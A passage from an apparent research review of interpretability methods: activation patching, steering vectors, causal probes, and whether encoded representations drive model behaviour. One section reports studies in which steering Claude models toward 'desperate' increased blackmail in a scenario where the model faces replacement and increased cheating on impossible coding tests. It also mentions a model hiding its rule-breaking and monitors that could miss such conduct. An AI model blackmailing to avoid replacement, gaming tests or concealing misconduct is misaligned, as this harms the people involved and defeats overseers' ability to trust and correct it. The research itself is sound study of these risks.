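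They also checked the translations by hand and found that some of the gains didn't reflect better translation. For example, the French word "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. After the patch, the model shifted from "avocado" to the expected "attorney", probably because the words for "lawyer" in most other languages don't also mean "avocado". This still supports a shared representation of meaning, but it makes the improvement in accuracy less impressive.

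### Meanings of words and relations between them

These results are compatible with those of Opiełka and colleagues, because the two studies use "concept" differently. In the translation experiments, a concept is the meaning of a word, such as "book", whereas Opiełka and colleagues use the term for the relation that the model has to apply, such as "antonym". A model could represent "book" in the same way in every language and still use a format-specific representation of the relation to apply to it.

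In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a similar division in Llama 2 7B. They identified attention heads that help the model copy the meaning of a whole word, and patched the outputs of about 80 of them from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one. The model then gave the first prompt's word in Chinese. When they instead patched function-vector heads between translation prompts, the output language changed and the word stayed the same.

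Ablating the word-copying heads also reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not on copying nonsense. This is good evidence that abstract representations of word meaning help drive answers. However, the word-copying heads aren't fully separate from the function-vector heads. In both Llama models that Feucht and colleagues tested, the head with the highest word-copying score was also the top function-vector head.

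It is less clear whether abstract representations of relations also drive answers. Dumas and colleagues patched whole states, which include the contributions of every head up to that point. Opiełka and colleagues patched one head at a time, so they could have missed a contribution spread over many heads. Suppose that corrupting the examples leaves the right answer 8 logits behind its only rival, and that restoring each of 16 concept heads would add 0.5 logits. Restoring one head would then raise the probability of the right answer from 0.03% to 0.06%, which looks like no effect, but restoring all 16 would raise it to 50%.

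Real models can show equally sharp thresholds. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) studied an error that depended on the prompt's format. Patching a single attention head in layer 10 never corrected the error, but patching any eight of the layer's even-numbered heads always did. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) fitted scores for how much each head helps or hinders a task, using different random seeds. It found that 84% of heads mattered in at least one fit, but only a small fraction mattered in every fit.

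Attention heads can also cancel one another's effects. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied a task in which Pythia-410M had to infer a rule from examples. Removing the heads that supported the right answer reduced the right answer's lead in log-probability by 0.25, and removing those that opposed it increased the lead by 0.29. Removing both groups together changed almost nothing.

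Steering with concept vectors partly addresses the problem, because it adds the outputs of several heads at once. But the concept vector for Llama 3.1 70B combined only five of the model's 5,120 heads, so its failure to introduce a relation without examples is weak evidence about what a larger group of heads could do.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations for their results. The concept heads might detect the relation and pass it to the function-vector heads, which apply it, or they might be part of a separate backup mechanism. A third possibility is that both sets of heads contribute directly to a single mechanism spread across the model.

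An experimenter could distinguish these by ablating a large group of concept heads twice, once in the intact model and once after ablating function-vector heads. Each time, the experimenter would measure how much the right answer's lead in logits falls because of the loss of the concept heads:

| Explanation | Fall with function-vector heads intact | Fall after ablating them |
|---|---|---|
| Concept heads play no part | none | none |
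| Concept heads are a separate backup | small | large |
| Concept heads work through function-vector heads | large | small |
| Both contribute to one distributed mechanism | moderate | about the same |

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found the backup pattern in GPT-2 Small when the model had to complete a sentence with the right name. One head's direct contribution to the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after the heads that normally supply that answer were removed, while a random head's contribution stayed near zero.

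The experimenter would have to ablate the function-vector heads only partly, because a model that can no longer do the task at all has no lead to reduce. The experimenter should also try groups of different sizes, up to several hundred heads, and compare each with an equal number of random heads from the same layers. Heads that make the answer more likely would need to be tested separately from heads that make it less likely, or their effects might cancel out.

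Ablation could show that the concept heads matter, but not that the model uses the abstract information in them. To show that, an experimenter would have to copy the outputs of all the concept heads from an intact prompt in one format into a corrupted prompt in another. The two prompts should contain different words so that the patch can't supply the answer directly. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) used a similar control, taking activations from prompts that followed the same rule but contained unrelated tokens. If the model relies on an abstract relation in these heads, outputs from multiple-choice questions should restore answers to open questions about as well as outputs from other open questions do. If only a matching format works, the heads' influence on the answer depends on format, even if their outputs look similar across formats.

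## Whether a direction that detects a concept also controls behaviour

Steering tests whether moving a model's activations along a concept's direction changes its output. The experimenter adds a vector during the run:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction and α is the strength. Opiełka and colleagues used this method to compare concept vectors with function vectors. Researchers often take v from a probe's weights or from the difference in means, which is the average activation for texts that express the concept minus the average for texts that do not.

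A patch takes its new value from a run on another prompt, but a steering vector can have any strength α, so an experimenter can keep raising α until the model's behaviour changes. Suppose adding a vector for desperation makes a model cheat on a programming task. Later layers evidently respond to that direction, but the model's own activations may never go that far along it, and they may have little or no component along it when the model cheats without steering. To argue that the model uses the direction, researchers also need to show that activations move along it when the behaviour occurs naturally, that steering the opposite way reduces the behaviour, and that steering within the natural range of activations is enough to cause it.

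### Three factors that determine the effect

The same steering vector can work well in one context and fail in another. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain this by splitting the vector's effect into three factors. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by adding up the probabilities of tokens associated with it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal.

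Let pᵢ be the probability of token i, and let rᵢ be 1 if the token expresses the concept and 0 if it does not. As α increases from zero, the token's logit rises at some rate uᵢ, which depends on v and on what the later layers do with it. The softmax converts this into a change in probability:

rate of change of pᵢ = pᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

Here ū is the average rate across all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. A token therefore gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the average. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives

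Σ pᵢrᵢ(uᵢ − ū) = Σ pᵢrᵢuᵢ − (Σ pᵢrᵢ)(Σ pᵢuᵢ)

The right-hand side is the covariance of r and u, with each token weighted by its probability. Since a covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation,

rate of change of the concept's probability = σ(u) × σ(r) × corr(r, u)

Shafran and Geva call the first factor capacity, which measures how much moving along v changes the output overall. The second is responsiveness, which is low when the concept's tokens are very improbable or already have nearly all the probability. The third is alignment, which measures whether the change favours the concept's tokens over others.

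Suppose a single token expresses the concept and has a probability of 0.1, and steering raises only that token's logit, at a rate of 2. Capacity is then 2 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6, and responsiveness is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. Alignment is 1, so the token's probability rises at a rate of 0.6 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.18. The table compares this with two other cases.

| Case | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Rate of change |
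|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept token at 0.1, its logit rises at rate 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.18 |
| The same, but concept token at 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Concept token at 0.1, rising at rate 2, and a rival at 0.8, rising at rate 3 | 0.92 | 0.3 | −0.22 | −0.06 |

In the last case, steering raises the concept's logit but raises the rival's logit faster, so the concept becomes less probable.

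The factors are not fully independent. In the second case, capacity falls along with responsiveness, although the later layers respond to v exactly as before. The choice of scale also matters, as it does with patching. Measured in log-odds, the concept token gains at the same rate, 2, in the first two cases.

### Testing the factors

Shafran and Geva tested the decomposition on 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took 16,000 passages of web text, added each concept's difference-in-means vector at the last token or one of the seven before it, and measured the change in the concept's probability at the last token. They compared cases in the top quarter for each factor with cases in the bottom quarter. Compared with cases where all three factors were high, the gain in the concept's probability was 84% smaller when only capacity was low and 95% smaller when only responsiveness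 was low. When alignment was low, adding the vector could make its concept less likely.

By definition, the effect of a very small step equals the product of the factors. The experiment adds evidence that the same pattern holds for real interventions, and that each factor is often low enough to noticeably reduce the effect.

Capacity was concentrated in few directions. At a typical activation, the model's sensitivity was spread over the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions, and these directions changed with the context. Difference-in-means vectors had 90% more capacity than random directions, while probe directions had only 38% more.

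The best direction for promoting a concept also changed with the context. Shafran and Geva calculated it separately for different texts, and in most models the directions for the same concept had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction calculated for one text had less than 10% of the alignment of another text's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in later ones.

The effect of an intervention can also depend on its position in the prompt. Shafran and Geva estimated how much a vector for green would raise the probability of "green" as the next word after "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The estimated effect was 3.2 times as large at the earlier word "green" as at the last token. Capacity was highest at the last token, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at "green".

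Responsiveness limits how far steering can change what a model talks about. While the text stayed fairly fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already in the top 2.5% of the vocabulary. This is a loose restriction, since 2.5% is about 3,200 tokens in Llama 3.1. But random vectors gave a similar result, so the limit seems to come mainly from the context.

### Causal probes

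If ordinary probes often pick directions with little capacity, restricting them to high-capacity directions should make them better at steering. Shafran and Geva tried this with what they call causal probes. For each concept, they kept the 128 directions to which the model's output was most sensitive, averaged over many texts. They then trained a linear probe, projecting its weights back into the subspace these directions span after every training step.

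To compare the probes, they steered each model as it continued 16 neutral openings, and an AI judge scored the text for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept. The median improvement over ordinary probes was 118% for Gemma 2 9B, 57% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 23% for Mistral 7B and 17% for Llama 3.1 8B. Median accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what an ordinary probe learns therefore helps it detect the concept but not control the output.

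Causal probes often did about as well as difference-in-means vectors, so in practice they may mainly correct a weakness of ordinary probes. They also provide limited evidence about which directions the model ordinarily uses, because the method selects directions that affect the output, much as DAS selects subspaces because patching them produces the predicted answer. Selecting directions this way should improve steering whether or not the model ordinarily uses them to express the concept.

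### Detection without control

Some directions detect a property almost perfectly and still fail to control the related behaviour. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (*Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, 2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about things that do not exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" The model made up an answer about 70% of the time. From the fifth layer onwards, a linear probe separated the invented names from real ones with an AUC of 1.000. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

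The difference-in-means vector between invented and real names separated them equally well, but adding it made the model refuse less often and make up more answers. A second detector, built from the output weights of cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately", cut made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. The cosine similarity between this detector and a direction that produces refusals was only 0.12.

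Galeone and colleagues found that this cosine does not work as a test of whether a detector can steer. In a case where steering succeeded, one direction both detected and controlled whether the model wrapped JSON, a data format, in code markers. Adding it removed the markers from every answer, while none of 100 random directions did. Yet a detector built from activations was nearly perpendicular to that direction too. The success is also less impressive than it sounds, because the direction came from the output weights of the two possible first tokens and the researchers added it in the last six layers, which is close to setting the first token directly.

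Galeone and colleagues partly repaired the failure by rotating the second detector 15° towards the refusal direction. With this vector, the model refused 60% of questions about subtle inventions, up from 13% without steering. They counted only one of 55 real questions as a possible false positive, meaning that the model wrongly refused it or spoiled the answer. In a smaller test, however, the unrotated detector produced refusals for 85% of invented names, compared with 90% after the rotation, so the rotation may have added little.

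#### A truth probe that controls the word "True"

A probe's direction can affect behaviour even when the features most aligned with it have little effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* studied how Gemma 2 9B judged factual statements when instructed to deceive. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few active features, to obtain 16,384 candidate features. It then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer switched between "True" and "False".

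| What they removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features that ranked high both for alignment with the probe and for influence on the output | 12.1% |
| 16 features chosen for their actual contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |

The first set did poorly because a feature can align closely with the probe but rarely be active. The third set accounted for activity and had nearly the same effect as removing the whole direction. The probe had therefore found something that affects the model's behaviour.

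Removing the features did not make the model more honest. In a run on 800 statements, removing the second set changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way, while accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These features made the model more likely to say "True", which is different from tracking which statements are true, although the same probe can detect both when they coincide.

#### Detecting a mistake without knowing how to fix it

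In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model to play a game where it combines six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out each move and can backtrack after a dead end. Linear probes could predict whether the final answer would be correct well before the model finished, and reached an AUC of about 0.94 by the end.

Nwadike and colleagues then tried steering towards correct answers using probe directions, difference-in-means vectors and vectors trained directly to make the right answer more likely. They varied the position, the strength and the part of the network, but found no consistent improvement. When they compared steering different numbers of attention heads on 256 problems, the best settings corrected five wrong answers but made three or four right answers wrong. Steering all 22 heads with probe directions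 corrected three wrong answers and made seven right answers wrong.

This is good evidence that the vectors are not useful for improving answers, but weaker evidence that the model does not use the signal. A representation of "this is going well" need not contain information about what to do next, and strengthening it on a bad path could even make the model less likely to backtrack. A test of use would therefore measure whether changing the signal changes how often the model backtracks. Steering did affect backtracking and solution length, but not consistently across methods.

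### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence so far that directions found by detecting concepts can control complex behaviour in a production model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they studied how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents 171 emotion concepts, from "happy" to "desperate". They claim that these representations influence behaviour, but take no position on whether the model feels anything.

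They extracted the vectors in four steps:

1. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it.
2. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, and then over all the stories for that emotion.
3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions.
4. They removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues, to reduce the influence of features unrelated to emotion.

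#### When the vectors are active

The vectors responded to emotional meaning in new text, including text that did not mention an emotion. For example, when a user reported taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the stated dose rose to dangerous levels, although the dose was the only part of the prompt that changed.

The emotion vectors also tracked the model's coming reply. Across eight prompts in which a user's emotion differed from the expected response, activation just before the reply correlated at 0.87 with activation during the reply, compared with 0.59 for activation at the end of the user's message. The vectors responded to whichever emotion was relevant at that point in the text, whether it belonged to the user, the assistant or a fictional character, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a lasting emotional state.

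In one programming test with an impossible requirement, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model's solutions failed. It was especially active when the model considered exploiting a pattern in the test cases, and its activation fell after the resulting shortcut passed. Steering experiments alone cannot show that the vector activates this way without intervention.

#### Effects on preferences

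Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used its choices to score each activity with Elo, the rating system used in chess. The scores correlated at 0.71 with how active the "blissful" vector was when the model read about each activity, and at −0.74 with how active the "hostile" vector was.

They then steered on the words describing half of the activities and left the other half unsteered as a control. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen equally often between two activities, it would now choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile".

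Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a vector's natural activation and the activities' scores predicted the effect of steering with that vector (r = 0.85). This is a harder test than showing that a few vectors work, because the natural data predicted both the direction and the relative size of the effect. However, the 35 emotions are not independent tests, because many of the vectors point in similar directions. The vectors vary most from unpleasant to pleasant, so one general signal for pleasantness could account for much of the 0.85 correlation.

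The steering was also very strong, at half the average length of the activation. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, notes that natural cosine similarities in the original dose experiments ranged from about −0.08 to 0.08. This means the natural component along an emotion vector was at most about 8% of the activation's length. The preference experiment therefore mainly shows what the vectors can do at strengths well beyond the natural range.

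#### Effects on blackmail and cheating

The tests of misconduct used much weaker steering. In one scenario, the model acts as a company's email assistant and learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version so often recognised the scenario as a test that it did not blackmail anyone.

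In the second test, the model had to write code that met impossible requirements. It could admit failure or cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. The table shows the results for the blackmail scenario and for one of seven coding tasks, with steering at 5% of the average activation length.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
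| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across the seven coding tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate", rising to about 70% when steered strongly towards it. Steering with "calm" had the opposite effect, with cheating falling from about 65% when steered strongly away from it to 10% when steered strongly towards it. Anthropic's shorter account of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes the 22% as the rate across several blackmail scenarios, so it may not be the rate for the single scenario discussed here.

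These results come closer to showing ordinary use than the preference experiment does. Pushing in opposite directions had opposite effects, and a push of 5% falls within the range of natural variation that Hong describes. But steering applied the push throughout the transcript, whereas natural activation varies. Steering away from "desperate" also subtracts a fixed amount, which can push the model past neutral instead of only removing the desperation that was present, just as setting a neuron to zero can reverse its signal.

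Neither general disturbance to the model nor pleasantness alone seems to explain the effects of steering with other emotions. Steering towards "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, although the two differ in pleasantness. Moderate steering towards "angry" increased it, but stronger steering led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, apparently because the model expressed fewer moral doubts.

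In a separate test of how the model responds to implausible beliefs, steering with the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made it more likely to agree with the user, and steering away from them made it harsher. When steered strongly towards "loving", the model encouraged a user who believed that their paintings predicted disasters.

#### Emotions or situations

A direction can control behaviour even if researchers have misidentified what it represents. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the emotion vectors may be a proxy for the kind of situation the model is in. People often describe running out of options as desperation, so a vector built from stories about desperate people would also capture the lack of options. Steering with that vector would then change behaviour because the vector includes part of the model's representation of the situation.

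The stories lend this some support. The stories for every emotion covered the same 100 topics, so the topics cannot explain the difference between "desperate" and "calm", but the model invented the characters' circumstances. In one of the published "desperate" stories, a man has bounced his rent check and "the pawn shop was his last option". Characters in the published "calm" stories tend to have manageable problems. Stories about calm people with no options left, and desperate people with several, would help separate the emotion from the circumstances.

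Peiris also cites Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions and vectors for negative emotions reduced them. A vector for a perfectionist personality had a similar effect to one for paranoia, although perfectionism is not an emotion. Peiris suggests that both put the model into a cautious context. The desperation signal also fell when the model settled on an illegitimate shortcut, which is consistent with either a change in the situation or a change in emotion.

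Peiris's argument from tone is less convincing. Steering the model towards "desperate" often increased cheating without making the text sound desperate, and Peiris takes this as evidence that desperation didn't cause the cheating. But a representation could affect what the model decides without affecting how it writes.

Peiris proposes separating the two readings by measuring the emotion vectors in episodes where Mythos Preview hid its own rule-breaking. Anthropic's report analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoder features, some of which responded to concealment and strategic manipulation. If those features were active while the emotion vectors stayed flat, a monitor based on the emotion vectors would miss this kind of misconduct. Peiris also suggests checking whether features for cheating become active before the desperation signal rises. If they do, desperation could not have started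 the process.

On both readings, the vectors affect behaviour. The readings differ on what a monitor should look for, and on whether making a model calmer would remove the cause of the misconduct or only something that usually accompanies it.

#### Replications on open models

Results on detecting emotion concepts have carried over to other models better than results on controlling behaviour. Hong repeated the first part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B, using all 171 emotions and 205,200 stories. In nine of 12 scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it, the vector for that emotion was the most active. For 139 of the 171 emotions, the correlation between the vector's activation and the model's preferences was above 0.3 or below -0.3.

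Steering gave the opposite result from the original. Steering with vectors that were naturally associated with preferred activities lowered the scores of the steered activities, with a correlation of −0.96 across 35 emotions. Hong suggests that positive emotion made Llama suppress unsafe activities so strongly that the average score fell, and interprets the strong correlation as evidence of a robust causal structure.

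But a correlation measures how consistent a relationship is, not how large the changes are, and these ranged only from about −5 to +1 Elo points. The vector for "content" lowered scores by 4.6 points, which would reduce a 50% chance of being chosen to about 49.3%. Hong steered at a single layer, while Sofroniew and colleagues steered across several middle layers, so Hong's steering may also have been too weak to reproduce the original effect. For now, the result is better evidence that preference steering failed to replicate in this set-up than that it works in reverse.

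*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering towards an emotion always raised the activation of that emotion in the nine models it tested, which had 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Raising this activation is much easier than changing a preference or a decision to cheat, because the intervention itself pushes activations towards the emotion. The increases ranged from 16 to 7,591 on the same scale, and the paper attributes much of this variation to differences in the geometry of the models' activations.

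### Using downstream connections to predict control

If a direction's effect depends on what later layers do with it, researchers should be able to predict whether it controls behaviour partly from its connections to those layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report testing this on features in Anthropic's models, and they describe the work as preliminary.

Two features were active on the question "What is the color of grass?", and both seemed to represent green. They responded to similar texts and promoted similar words. But suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

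Goel and colleagues ranked each feature's connections to later features by their strength and by how often the features were active together. The effective feature connected to later features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green", while the ineffective one connected mainly to features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. They therefore expected the second feature to matter when the prompt asked for the code for green. Suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue, although the feature had been inert on the earlier question about green.

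To test whether this works more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature had a steering effect on a given prompt. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the candidates, and scored the position of the feature that had the effect from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average position of the right feature |
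|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream connections improved the predictions more than the words a feature promotes did, but the predictions were still poor. The size of the improvement is also uncertain because there were only ten groups.

Goel and colleagues then applied the method to several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a similar blackmail scenario. Haiku usually recognised the test and refused to take part. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Steering towards that feature made the model blackmail, but steering towards the others did not. A monitor that treated all these features equally would therefore risk confusing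 a model describing desperation with one about to act on it.

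## Structures a model encodes but fails to apply

Whether a model uses a representation can depend on the question, as with the feature for green that mattered only when the prompt asked for a colour code. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation deployable for a context if it helps cause the model's response to that context, and inert for that context if it does not. They call it flexibly deployable if it also helps cause the model's responses in contexts other than the one that gave rise to it, such as a new task.

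Ravichander and colleagues' classifiers encoded tense but did not use it, because it could not help with their only task. Lepori and colleagues studied a more puzzling case, in which a model encodes the structure it needs for a task and still gets the task wrong.

### Learning a grid from a random walk

The structure comes from graph tracing, a task that Park and colleagues introduced in 2025. An experimenter assigns 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", to the squares of a 4 × 4 grid, then moves randomly between neighbouring squares, writing down the word at each step. The model sees only this list. To continue it correctly, the model has to name a word from a square next to the last word's square.

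*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) reproduced the main results with Llama 3.1 8B. After roughly 1,000 words, the model put about 90% of its probability on valid next words. Arditi also averaged a late layer's activations for each of the 16 words and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. The plot had come to resemble the grid, with neighbouring words close together.

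Lepori and colleagues measured this resemblance in two ways, using each word's average activation over a recent stretch of the walk. The first measure, a normalised Dirichlet energy, compares neighbours with all pairs of words:

energy = Σ over neighbours ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ over all pairs ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Suppose A, B and C form a line with B in the middle. If their activations lie at 0, 1 and 2 on some axis, the energy is (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 4), or 0.33. If the activations of B and C trade places, it rises to (4 + 1)/6, or 0.83. The second measure is the correlation between the words' distances in activation space and the number of steps between them on the grid.

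Lepori and colleagues tested three of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 13B on grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. The models generally came to encode the layout as the context grew, but in a few combinations of model and layout, the encoded arrangement formed early and then degraded.

### Failing to use the grid

The first test changed only where the walk appeared. In one version, the walk began the model's own response, and the model had to continue it. In the other, it was part of a user's message that asked for the next word, so a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the prediction. The models reliably named a valid word in the first version but struggled in the second, even though they encoded the layout about equally well in both, if anything slightly better in the user's message. Lengthening the walk to 1,500 tokens did not help.

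In the second test, the models had to apply a rule to the grid. After the walk, the prompt gave examples that paired a word with the word two squares below it, then a new word for the model to pair in the same way. Other rules used the word one square down, or two down and one across. The words are arbitrary, so only the walk shows which word lies below which.

On the 4 × 4 grid, accuracy was about 40% for both the one-square and the two-square rule. Neither figure is clear evidence that the models used the grid. For the one-square rule, a model that picked any word that had appeared next to the queried word in the walk would be right about 30% of the time. For the two-square rule, the grid contains only eight valid pairs, and the prompt used six of them as examples. Those six pairs cover 12 of the 16 words and the question names another, so a model that guessed among the remaining three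 would be right a third of the time.

Accuracy rose substantially when the prompt explicitly stated each word's coordinates, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4 × 4 grid. The models could therefore often infer the rule, but they mainly struggled to work out the positions from the walk. Extra demonstrations of the whole task did not solve the problem.

Lepori and colleagues also found that the activations for the same words reflected the grid less faithfully in the rule examples than in the walk. This complicates the claim that the models had the structure and ignored it, because the activations at the words to which the rule applied may no longer have contained all of the structure present earlier in the text.

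Models that write out their reasoning did better, but only on some layouts. Lepori and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Several did well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models reached ceiling accuracy when the prompt stated the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often mentioned a grid of the right size, but naming the grid is easier than placing each word in it. Removing the written reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse but sometimes made Flash substantially better. These models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

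#### What a patching test would add

Lepori and colleagues define inertness as having no causal role, but their evidence comes from accuracy and geometry. Low accuracy doesn't show whether a model ignores the grid or uses it badly. If the rule is to move two squares down and the model names the word one square down, its answer is wrong but may still depend on the grid.

Patching could separate these cases. An experimenter could write two walks that follow the same path over grids that are identical except that two words, one of them the right answer, have traded places. The examples and the question could then stay the same while the right answer changed. The next step would be to copy only the subspace that encodes the grid from one walk into the other. If this shifted probability from one word to the other, the grid would be deployable for the rule, even if neither word became the model's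 first choice.

### What drives the continuation of a walk

Researchers have intervened on the simpler task of continuing the walk. Arditi argues that a model can do this without any map by using an induction circuit, which copies earlier sequences. In this circuit, previous-token heads record, at each word, which word came before it, and induction heads use these records to find what followed the current word last time. Any word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk must be its neighbour, so copying it always gives a valid answer.

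Zeroing the outputs of the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy from about 90% to 40%, while zeroing those of 32 random heads left it at about 85%. With the induction heads zeroed, the plot of the activations still resembled the grid, so the grid arrangement was not enough to keep accuracy up. Removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut accuracy to about 30% and broke up the grid.

The second result suggests that the grid could be a by-product of previous-token heads, which mix information about each word with information about the word before it. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour on the grid. Arditi took 16 random vectors, added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, and found that a plot of the results resembled the grid. This toy model does not explain why the grid appears only late in the walk, even though previous-token heads are active from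 the start.

Arditi's account also suggests another explanation for the models' failure in Lepori and colleagues' first test. When a model continues a walk, the current token is a word on the grid, and induction heads can look up what followed it earlier. At the start of a reply to a user, the current token is a formatting marker, so the same lookup finds nothing useful. The models may have failed because they could no longer use this copying shortcut. If so, their success at continuing the walk is only weak evidence that they used the grid for that task.

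Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tested the grid more directly by removing a three-dimensional subspace that contained it. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, compared with 89.7% after removing a random subspace of the same size. This is evidence that the model uses something in the removed subspace. But Ransome chose its directions because the words varied widely along them, so a random subspace is a weak control. The removed subspace might also hold the record of previous words that the induction circuit needs.

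#### Patching a grid into a ring

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) compared walks on a 16-word grid with walks on a 16-word ring, again in Llama 3.1 8B. They paired 1,400-token prompts that ended on the same word, then copied the whole state at the last token from one prompt into the other. They measured the effect by subtracting the average logit of the word's neighbours in one layout from the average logit of its neighbours in the other.

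Across 200 pairs, patching after layer 16 transferred 60% of the preference for the source's layout, compared with 86% after layer 26 and 99% after layer 30. By layer 26, the patched model also favoured neighbours that had never appeared beside the current word in the receiving prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as evidence that the patch carries more than copied word pairs.

The late-layer figures are less informative than they look, because layer 30 is near the end of a 32-layer network, where copying the whole state nearly copies the output. The unseen neighbours are also a weak test. They were missing from the receiving prompt, but the source prompt had 1,400 tokens and the grid has only 24 links and the ring 16, so an induction circuit could have found the neighbours there and the patch would have carried over the result.

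Steering is a stricter test because it does not copy a prompt-specific answer. Kowalyshyn and colleagues subtracted the average state for the ring from the average state for the grid and added five times this difference to the model's state on new ring prompts. This recovered 45% of the gap between the layouts. A random vector of the same length recovered 2%, and a vector computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. But it was much harder to steer the model towards specific links that the prompt had not shown.

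Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the overall layout work in parallel. They also found that when a prompt mixed walks from both layouts, the activations encoded both in perpendicular subspaces. However, one of their measures is evidence against their conclusion. The Dirichlet energy for the ring, which is lower when the match is closer, rose from 0.785 in short contexts to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens.

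Their intervention results are consistent with those of Lepori and colleagues, since both found that models can continue a walk. At most, the patching and steering show that a model can use information about the layout for the task that produced it. Neither method tests whether a model can apply the layout to a new rule.

### Answers that a probe can read but the model does not give

A model can also seem to encode the right answer to a question while giving the wrong one. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) used questions from CLadder, a causal reasoning benchmark, in which the stated facts contradict common sense. One prompt describes a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 such questions, open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters gave the right yes-or-no answer 35–53% of the time. A linear probe on the last token's activation recovered the right answer at least 96.9%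 of the time, even though Ding and Zhang had trained it only on questions that agreed with common sense.

They then intervened on Qwen2.5 7B at layer 27:

- **Removing the direction:** They compared the model's output on pairs of prompts that exchanged cause and effect. Removing the direction that best separated such pairs reduced the difference in output by 96.3%, while removing a random direction left it almost unchanged.
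- **Moving along the direction:** Changing only how far the state extended along it shifted accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.
- **Replacing the whole state:** They took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and copied in the state from a matching commonsense question. This corrected 57.1% of the answers.

None of these results shows that the model uses the encoded answer. Ding and Zhang built the direction from the differences between such pairs, so removing it should make the pairs look more alike whatever it represents. Erasing the answer from the activations with LEACE reduced the difference in output by only 21.6%. Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers, so replacing the whole state at layer 27 comes close to replacing its answer. Copying in unrelated answers would correct about half of the errors, because only two answers are possible.

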